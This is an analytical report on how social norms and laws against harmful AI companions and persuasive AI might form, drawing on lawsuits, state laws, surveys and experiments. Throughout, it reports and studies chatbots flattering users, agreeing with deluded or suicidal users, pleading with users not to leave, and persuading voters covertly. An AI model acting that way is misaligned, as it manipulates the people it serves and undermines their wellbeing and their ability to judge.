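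*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general suing are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. If people come to see hostility to chatbots as a Republican position, a norm might spread quickly among Republicans and stall elsewhere. But Arizona's Democratic attorney general also joined the suit, and California and New York, both led by Democrats, had acted through legislation.

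### What the states allege about flattery and dependence

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the suits rest on consumer-protection laws, which forbid companies to mislead customers. The states say OpenAI told parents and other users that ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves. They say the product falsely appeared safe because of OpenAI's non-profit origins, its unkept promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and the app's age rating of 12 or 13 and over.

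The states cite sycophancy as evidence of motive. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and had it simulate human emotion so that people would trust it, use it more and come to depend on it. They say the chatbot then abused this trust by agreeing with users who were deluded or planning violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused it of "pretending to be their fake friend".

To prove all of this, the states would have to establish several separate things:

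1. ChatGPT flattered users more than an honest assistant would.
2. OpenAI knew this and accepted it, or wanted it, because flattery kept people using the product.
3. Flattery made particular people dependent or reinforced their delusions.
4. The dependence or delusion led to the injury.

The trials of sycophantic chatbots provide evidence for the first step in many models, but little for the last two. Internal documents could settle the second step, as they did for tobacco.

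A state could also win without proving any of these steps. A jury could find that OpenAI broke the law by exaggerating its safety, even if its design was no worse than its competitors'. Such a verdict would establish that companies must not mislead parents, but it wouldn't settle whether they may design a chatbot to keep people talking if they are open about it.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and break reminders, and that rules should apply to the whole industry.

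### What the companion laws require

New York passed the first American law on AI companions in May 2025, and it took effect that November. It covers systems that simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. Companies must have a procedure for noticing when users express suicidal thoughts and refer them to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a person, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

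California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It too requires a procedure for suicidal users, and a notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

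The two laws barely address engagement. Someone who chats for two hours every night will never see a reminder that appears after three. Both laws would still allow the messages De Freitas and his colleagues recorded, which try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye, as long as the app had made clear that it wasn't human. Neither law forbids companies to train chatbots on approval ratings or session length.

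An early version of California's Senate Bill 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from giving users unpredictable rewards or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. The legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill. A stricter bill, Assembly Bill 1064, would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the company could rule out certain foreseeable harms, including the chatbot putting validation ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. Governor Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed Senate Bill 243, arguing that it was so broad that it could end up banning children from using these tools altogether.

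In 2026, Washington State's House Bill 2225 targeted manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged, which is much closer to a rule about design than a reminder is.

McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that companies are seeking wording that exempts some of their key products from such rules. Some exemptions are sensible, such as those in Senate Bill 243 for customer-service bots and for video-game characters that can discuss only the game. But exempting general assistants would leave out the chatbots that many people confide in. It could also weaken a norm by suggesting that the danger lies in a few disreputable apps and that the same behaviour is acceptable in a program people use for work.

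### Few rules on persuasion

Since 2019, California law has forbidden using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A campaign can comply by disclosing that the bot is a bot. In the trials of political persuasion, people knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their minds, so disclosure alone probably doesn't remove much of the effect.

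The European Union goes further with its AI Act, which since February 2025 has prohibited AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The rule distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion. It may be hard to enforce against a political chatbot, because one changed vote does no obvious harm to the voter, and an argument full of inaccurate claims looks much like an honest one.

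In polls, opposition to AI that recommends how to vote is about as strong as parents' opposition to AI as a child's main friend, yet AI companions have attracted far more new legislation. One possible reason is that grieving parents can testify about AI companions, while voters misled by a chatbot may never find out.

### Seven months from lawsuit to law

Garcia's suit provides a starting point for measuring how quickly institutions responded.

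| Event | Date | Months after Garcia's suit |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia sues Character.AI | 22 October 2024 | 0 |
| New York enacts its companion law | 9 May 2025 | 7 |
| The Raines sue OpenAI | 26 August 2025 | 10 |
| California enacts Senate Bill 243 | 13 October 2025 | 12 |
| Kentucky sues Character.AI | 8 January 2026 | 15 |
| Florida sues OpenAI | 1 June 2026 | 19 |
| Eight more states sue OpenAI | 14 October 2026 | 24 |

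The first chatbot statute came about eight months before the first state lawsuit, which followed the first private lawsuit by 15 months. With tobacco, that interval was about forty years, from the first smokers' lawsuits in 1954 to the first state lawsuit in 1994.

Much of this speed comes from copying. Lawyers could reuse arguments from the cases against social media companies, which had borrowed from tobacco litigation. Legislators had spent years debating children's use of social media and were anxious not to be late again. These advantages may last, but they show that institutions have learned to respond faster, not that the public has changed its mind.

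The dates are an especially poor guide to public disapproval in New York, where the companion law was part of a large budget bill and legislators who voted for it may have had no opinion about chatbots. Lawsuits by attorneys general are better evidence, because most attorneys general face elections and would be unlikely to sue a popular company if they expected voters to object. But the suits suggest only that they expect support for protecting children from serious injury, which almost everyone already favours. In YouGov's January survey, 88% thought AI tools should not be allowed to encourage self-harm or explain how to do it.

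A lawsuit can also make a norm form faster instead of reflecting one that already exists. Parents learn from news of a case that other parents are angry, much as Americans learned what others thought from the reaction to the Supreme Court's decisions. To test this, pollsters would have to ask the same people, before and after a major trial, what they think others approve of. For companions, the last of the four dates also requires a clear decline in the practice, and none of the surveys described here shows one.

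### The flattering update of April 2025

The quickest product change came within days, without a new law. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people excessively. Users posted examples online, including praise for absurd business ideas and for decisions to stop taking medicine. On 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's explanation fits the account of how training on approval produces flattery. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of other signals that had limited flattery. In tests before the release, ordinary users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly wrong with it, but OpenAI released it anyway.

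This episode is the best evidence that people can enforce a norm against sycophancy. The behaviour was obvious, anyone could share a screenshot, and mocking the chatbot carried no stigma. OpenAI could also fix the problem easily by going back to a version that customers already liked. Subtler flattery might have escaped notice, and the models that Cheng and colleagues tested later were still sycophantic.

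### Closing the chats to minors

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, and the ban took effect in November. Robb, a researcher at Common Sense Media, links the ban to the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. The company also faced pressure from regulators and legislators, so it is unclear how much its managers cared about public disapproval and how much about the cost of losing in court.

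The change was still a large concession because it removed the main feature from children's accounts, while a time limit would only have reduced their use of the companions. Adults kept the same product. In August 2026 OpenAI likewise separated children from adults, instead of changing the design for everyone, by introducing ChatGPT for Teens with stricter safeguards and parental controls.

If these changes reflected a norm among companies, competitors would adopt them without waiting for a lawsuit and criticise any firm that didn't. OpenAI's reply to the states suggests a different attitude, because the company noted that many other AI products lack its protections and asked for binding rules for all AI products. Like Meta, it may fear losing users if it alone accepts limits.

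### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users thought of the older model as a friend or partner and found GPT-5 cold. They protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users organised petitions and a "keep4o" campaign, and some pointed out bitterly that they would lose their companions the day before Valentine's Day. This time OpenAI did not give in, and it retired the model on 13 February.

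OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o can be explained without a norm. The company said hardly anyone used the model any more, and companies regularly retire old models. The retirement still looks like a response to disapproval, because GPT-4o was the model in the Raine case and had become notorious for flattery.

The protests are clearer evidence. A committed minority defended a practice and succeeded for six months. Its members had lost something they valued, while people who disapproved of AI companions gained nothing personally from the model's removal and had less reason to organise. A company can also change a chatbot for all its users overnight, which no manufacturer could do with every cigarette in the country. If it makes the chatbot less flattering or clingy, it should expect its most attached customers to object first, and these will often be the people the change was meant to protect.

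## Whether the conditions that sped earlier norms hold for AI

OpenAI took GPT-4o away from all its users in a day, whereas Americans needed more than a decade to replace the cars that ran on leaded gasoline. How soon a norm forms depends partly on how fast the product can change, but people also have to notice the harm, blame somebody for it and have something else to switch to. Based on the first condition alone, a norm against harmful AI would form sooner than any of the earlier ones. On the other three conditions, AI companions and persuasive AI differ from each other as much as they differ from cigarettes.

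### One update for everyone

A few companies supply most of the AI that people confide in. The Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed companion users and found that 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 64% had used Google's Gemini, compared with 8% for Character.AI. If OpenAI and Google made their assistants less flattering, most of these people would get the change whether or not they disapproved of flattery.

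Companies can reverse an update as easily as they release it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of users' protests in August 2025. Refiners had a reason not to return to leaded gasoline because they had paid for equipment to make unleaded, but an AI company that removes flattery has no such investment to protect.

Users who dislike a change can also move to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. A small firm could build a companion on one and advertise the warmth that larger firms had removed. That would weaken a norm on companions but not defeat it, since most people will probably keep using the assistant they already have. But a few determined persuasion campaigns are enough to do harm. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as an older GPT-4o, and an update from OpenAI would not change such a model.

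### What people learned from social media

Parents and legislators began debating chatbots right after a long argument over Instagram. In Issues' *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions* (2026), a set of letters responding to an essay on teenagers and chatbots, Common Sense Media writes that "we've seen this movie before". Schneier on Security's *AI and the Evolution of Social Media* (2024), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, also argues that the public has been warned about AI early enough to act.

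AI companies have little public trust to draw on if they want to cast doubt on evidence of harm. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 59% of American adults distrust companies to manage AI responsibly. In 1966, by contrast, most smokers thought people would stay unconvinced that smoking causes cancer until the tobacco industry admitted it.

But distrust doesn't keep people away from a product. In the same survey, 49% of adults used chatbots and 40% thought AI would make society worse. The share who distrusted the government's ability to regulate AI, also 67%, suggests that some people who dislike the industry may not support laws against it either. People also don't always apply a lesson from one product to the next, as young Americans' mixed views of e-cigarettes show.

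Experience with social media has clearly sped up laws on children's use of AI companions. It probably helps less against persuasion by chatbots. People learned to look out for false posts and fake accounts, which others can see and report, but a chatbot talks to people one at a time, in conversations that others don't see.

### Victims with names

Americans had been driving drunk for decades before Cari Lightner's death made national news, but Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Early publicity like this gives reporters a story and legislators a reason to act.

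The comparison is imperfect because Cari was walking beside a road and nobody disputed what killed her, while the boys in the chatbot cases were users themselves. OpenAI blames Adam Raine's death on misuse of its product. Blaming the user is less persuasive here than it was with adult smokers, because the boys were so young.

Publicity about deaths could also produce a narrow norm. Nearly everyone already opposes a chatbot that explains suicide methods to a child. A company could prevent such responses and still tune its product to keep adults talking. The campaign against the "killer drunk" similarly left many Americans comfortable with driving after a drink or two.

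Persuasive AI has no victim comparable to a parent who has lost a child. A voter who changes her mind after talking to a campaign's chatbot may believe she did so for good reasons.

### A plainer chatbot as the designated driver

Designated drivers gave people an easy alternative to driving drunk, and a less engaging assistant might give people an easy alternative to AI companions. 9to5Mac's *Siri AI won’t be your friend, and here’s why that really matters* praises Apple for designing its assistant not to encourage pseudo-relationships. Many people could switch to such an assistant without much regret. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked companion users how they would feel if they could no longer discuss personal matters with AI, 36% said they would not miss it at all, 40% said they would miss it a bit and 24% said they would miss it a lot.

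Having a designated driver didn't change the evening for anyone else, though, while a less flattering chatbot takes something from every user who likes being flattered. Most people preferred flattery in the choice that Ibrahim and colleagues offered. Schneier and Sanders add in their essay that an assistant becomes harder to leave as it learns more about its user. The quarter who would miss their AI a lot are probably also the people a norm would most need to reach.

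A campaign that gives up AI persuasion needs a substitute. It can go back to volunteers and ordinary advertisements, but it may lose votes if its opponent keeps using AI. Friends who chose a designated driver didn't face this problem because they weren't competing with anyone.

### Disapproval with nothing to react to

Many users of AI companions hide their use even from their partner. In *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) surveyed young adults who had a partner and also regularly used an AI romantic companion. 30% said their partner didn't know about their use, and another 25% said their partner was only somewhat or mostly aware of it. More than two thirds thought it important that their partner not learn the full extent of their use.

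In the logistic model's invented example of smoking near children, people saw the practice 40 times a year. Suppose instead that someone hears about a friend's AI companion twice a year, that disapproving listeners show their disapproval half the time, and that one such reaction in twenty changes a mind. Then *r* is 2 × 1/2 × 1/20, or 0.05, and disapproval takes about 44 years to rise from 10% to 50%.

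That estimate covers only what people see of each other. A popular chatbot behaves much the same for everyone, so a single user can show its behaviour to millions. Users exposed the flattering update of April 2025 this way, and De Freitas and his colleagues tested companion apps themselves and exposed replies meant to keep users from leaving. Privacy therefore slows norms about using companions much more than norms about designing them.

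Persuasive AI is harder to expose in this way, because a campaign can send each voter different arguments and only the campaign has all the transcripts. A journalist could pose as a voter and publish the replies, but would not know how many real voters had received similar ones.

### Harm and benefit to the user

Most of the harm from an AI companion falls on the person who chose it, and personal choice was the tobacco industry's most durable defence. Partners can suffer too. In a survey by Willoughby and colleagues, half of the users wished their partner behaved more like their AI companion, and use was associated with less stable relationships. The survey can't show which came first, since unhappy couples may be more likely to turn to AI. Partners also can't object to a companion they don't know about.

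Many users also believe that AI does them good. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 59% agreed that it gives them the support they need, and 77% often or sometimes felt better after using it, while 16% felt worse. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) reports smaller effects. Among people who had used a chatbot, about 17% felt less lonely because of it, 8% felt lonelier, and the rest noticed no change. The wider public is more sceptical. In a Pew survey described in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), 36% thought chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for depression, and 17% thought they do more to help.

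Satisfied users will resist a norm against AI companions in general, but they won't necessarily resist one against a particular design. Most Americans who turned against drunk driving kept drinking, and someone who values an AI companion may still resent it when the app pleads with her not to leave.

Persuasive AI harms people who never used it, because everyone lives under the government that persuaded voters helped elect. That ought to make disapproval easier. But it is as hard to trace a bad law to a chatbot's argument as it was to trace a child's illness to one car's leaded exhaust.

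### Slow studies and industry money

AI companies often replace their models before researchers finish studying them. This matters more for harms that take years to appear, such as lasting dependence, than for a norm about how chatbots should behave, because an auditor can repeat a test for flattery or clinginess on each new model within days. Campaigners can also push for a norm before long studies are finished, as the non-smokers' movement did.

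The industry can also fund opposition. Schneier and Sanders complain that Congress takes millions of dollars from large technology companies and that laws limiting those companies' behaviour seem "a bridge too far". Companies have already asked for exemptions from chatbot safety laws. But AI companies have less in common than tobacco companies did. Apple earns most of its money from devices and has little need for long conversations, and OpenAI has asked for rules that would also bind its competitors. Similar disagreements between companies helped preserve the limits on lead.

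Rules on political persuasion also face opposition from legislators, because those who expect to use AI in their next campaign have a personal reason not to restrict it.

### Persuasion that goes unnoticed

People notice smoke as soon as they breathe it, but they usually don't notice when an AI has misled them. Even people who know they are arguing with a chatbot have little chance of checking its many claims. Commercial persuasion may be even harder to spot. In their essay, Schneier and Sanders point out that a user can't easily tell whether a chatbot recommends a product because it is good or because the manufacturer paid.

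Some people notice covert persuasion, as some users did in the trial by Velez and colleagues. Disapproval can also start with people who weren't misled. A losing candidate has a strong motive to investigate the winner's chatbots, and a former employee could leak the chatbots' instructions, much as the Facebook documents were leaked to the press. A leak could act as a trigger, but it wouldn't give people the everyday occasions to object that smoky restaurants did.

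### Whether companions shield users from other people

Knox and colleagues suggest that if people spend more of their social lives with AI, they will hear less from one another, both directly and through friends of friends. This could reduce "social pressure to change norms" and freeze a society's values. Tobacco and drunk driving did not present this difficulty. Smokers, for example, still heard from their families, their doctors and people sitting nearby. Knox and colleagues also expect agreeable AI companions to reinforce what users already think, which could include the belief that there is nothing wrong with AI companions.

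If AI companions replaced a quarter of the conversations in which someone might show disapproval, *r* in the logistic model would fall by a quarter, and each stage of the change would take a third longer. The delay would be greatest among the heaviest users.

Knox and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and there is some indirect evidence for it. In one experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies about a quarrel were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, two of the three groups became less comfortable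 asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The exception was the group whose chatbot drew on a questionnaire participants had filled in beforehand. Because every group used a chatbot, the study can't show that AI caused the decline.

Other studies found less evidence that chatbots harm people's relationships. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships, but the trial was probably too small to detect effects the size of those found in larger trials. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the sycophantic chatbot didn't reduce the time people spent with others over three weeks. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey of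 companion users, only 11% said they would generally rather talk to AI than to friends and family, and 6% said their AI sometimes discouraged them from talking to other people.

Users evidently still hear disapproval. One person interviewed for *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) said that family and friends complained about "me interacting with chatbots too much". So far the evidence supports a small change in whom people want to confide in. The argument predicts that users lose track of what other people approve of, but the studies didn't test this because they measured comfort, effort and time with others. A companion could even help spread a norm if its developer trained it to encourage time with friends, as Knox and colleagues recommend.

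### Persuasive AI in the debate about AI

Tobacco companies had to buy advertisements and hire scientists to defend smoking, whereas AI companies, or anyone else with a stake in the outcome, could use the AI product itself to argue their case.

Schneier and Sanders warn that AI can make an opinion seem more common than it is by simulating thousands or even millions of people. They cite a network of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts, uncovered in 2023, that appeared to run on ChatGPT. The best-supported accelerator of norms is learning that others share one's disapproval. Fake accounts that praised AI companions would have the opposite effect, because people who disapproved would conclude that they were alone. Opponents of AI could use fake accounts too. Once readers suspected both sides, they could learn little about what others think, even from genuine disapproval online.

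Labelling the accounts as bots might help. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner. Bots won more cooperation than humans, but lost this advantage when players learned that their partner was a bot. A label may therefore stop a bot from passing as a member of the public, though it probably wouldn't make the bot's arguments much less persuasive.

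A company could also influence the debate through its chatbot's answers. Someone who wonders whether she talks to ChatGPT too much may well ask ChatGPT. Her question would start a sustained conversation on the subject, and Velez and colleagues found such conversations far more persuasive than passing remarks. Their results show that the method could work, but they are not evidence that any company uses it.

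### What shame does to lonely users

Shame is part of the reason some people turn to chatbots. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* did not want to be the friend who always has problems, and those in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) valued confiding without social consequences. If other people mock them for using a chatbot, they have another thing to hide. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* describes stigma leading users to reach out to others less.

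People hide their use of AI companions in several ways. One participant interviewed by Lee and colleagues told their adult children that the AI was for business. As public interest in people with AI partners grew, other participants began to prefer invite-only forums, where strangers could not harass them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, describes a fear that people treat users as "morally lesser".

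Secrecy is most dangerous for people in crisis, because a friend who would have intervened may never find out. One respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey called AI a place to "vent my suicidal feelings without fear of judgment or action".

Shame may not reduce use among people already attached to an AI companion. The participants in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* who saw harm in their companionship continued it anyway. But interviews with current users leave out people who never started because they were embarrassed, and Australian smokers who felt more disapproval took more steps towards quitting. A norm aimed at users could therefore reduce the number of users and still make life worse for those who remain.

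### A norm for designers

If people disapproved of the design rather than the user, a user could complain about a clingy app without apologising for having one. In *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, calls for a ban on emotionally immersive companions for minors. Knox and colleagues would keep companions but have them disagree gently when appropriate, respond warmly when users want to leave, and come with a published plan for what happens if the company discontinues them. Ibrahim and colleagues also favour changing the models rather than relying on users to choose less flattering ones.

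A norm for designers has to change the behaviour of far fewer people, but those people lose money by following it. Disapproval from customers and potential recruits might persuade one company to comply, but it would be less likely to keep the whole industry complying while each firm feared losing users to the others. This kind of norm therefore probably needs support from laws or lawsuits. It also doesn't fully cover persuasion, because even if a developer refuses to train a model to deceive voters, a campaign can train an open model to do so.

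Disapproval of designers could also spread to users, as disapproval of smoke in shared air spread to smokers. If campaigners call AI companions poison, people may think less of anyone who uses them.

### Objections that disapproval is premature or paternalistic

In a letter in Issues, Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard and a colleague object to keeping teenagers away from chatbots altogether. They argue that teenagers will need to be fluent with AI, and that blocking access "creates its own harm" and distracts from making better chatbots. They propose that minors choose a role for the chatbot, such as tutor, at the start of each conversation. The chatbot could not then start acting as a friend or therapist, and companies could switch off the companion role below a certain age.

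The objection is stronger for adults. Trials have found mostly small and conflicting effects on loneliness, and *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that most of the users it studied turned to chatbots during difficult periods and kept their human relationships. One respondent to a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center was isolated by poor health and relied on AI for company, so telling them to see friends instead would be useless and unkind.

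How paternalistic a norm is depends on what it condemns. A rule against pleading with users who have said goodbye only makes the company respect a decision the user has made, while a rule against warmth overrides what many users want. A rule against flattery falls somewhere in between, since most people in the experiment preferred flattery, but 35% of companion users complained that their AI sometimes agreed with them too much. A norm on persuasion can condemn false claims and hidden sponsors while still letting voters hear an honest argument from a machine.

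The charge that disapproval is premature also applies more to condemning users than to condemning designs. If later research shows that a design was harmless, a company can restore it with an update, but a person who has lost friends or put off seeking help because of stigma can't undo the damage so easily. It is therefore reasonable to demand much stronger evidence before condemning users.

### The accelerators applied to AI

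The first five rows below follow the earlier ranking by strength of evidence. The conditions in the last two seem to favour a norm on AI but are supported by less historical evidence.

| Accelerator | AI companions | Persuasive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Showing people that others already share their view | Partly present: clear majorities object to companions for children, but not to companions for adults | Partly present: most people oppose AI that recommends how to vote, but polls say less about other persuasion |
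| Restricting a visible act that most people already oppose | Partly present: outsiders can test the product, but use is private | Absent: voters and regulators rarely see the conversations |
| Tightening rules in steps, starting where support is strongest | Present: laws and companies have begun with children | Partly present: a few rules cover undisclosed bots and harmful manipulation |
| Offering an easy substitute for the harmful act | Partly present: plainer assistants exist, but many users prefer flattery | Absent: a campaign that gives up AI may lose votes to one that doesn't |
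| Drawing attention to victims other than the user | Partly present: bereaved parents are prominent, but the children who died were users | Absent: nobody can identify the people harmed |
| Central control of the product | Present: a few companies can update most people's chatbots | Partly present: campaigns can use open-weight models instead |
| Recent experience of a similar harm | Present: social media has made parents and legislators wary | Partly present: people know about fake accounts but less about persuasion in private chats |
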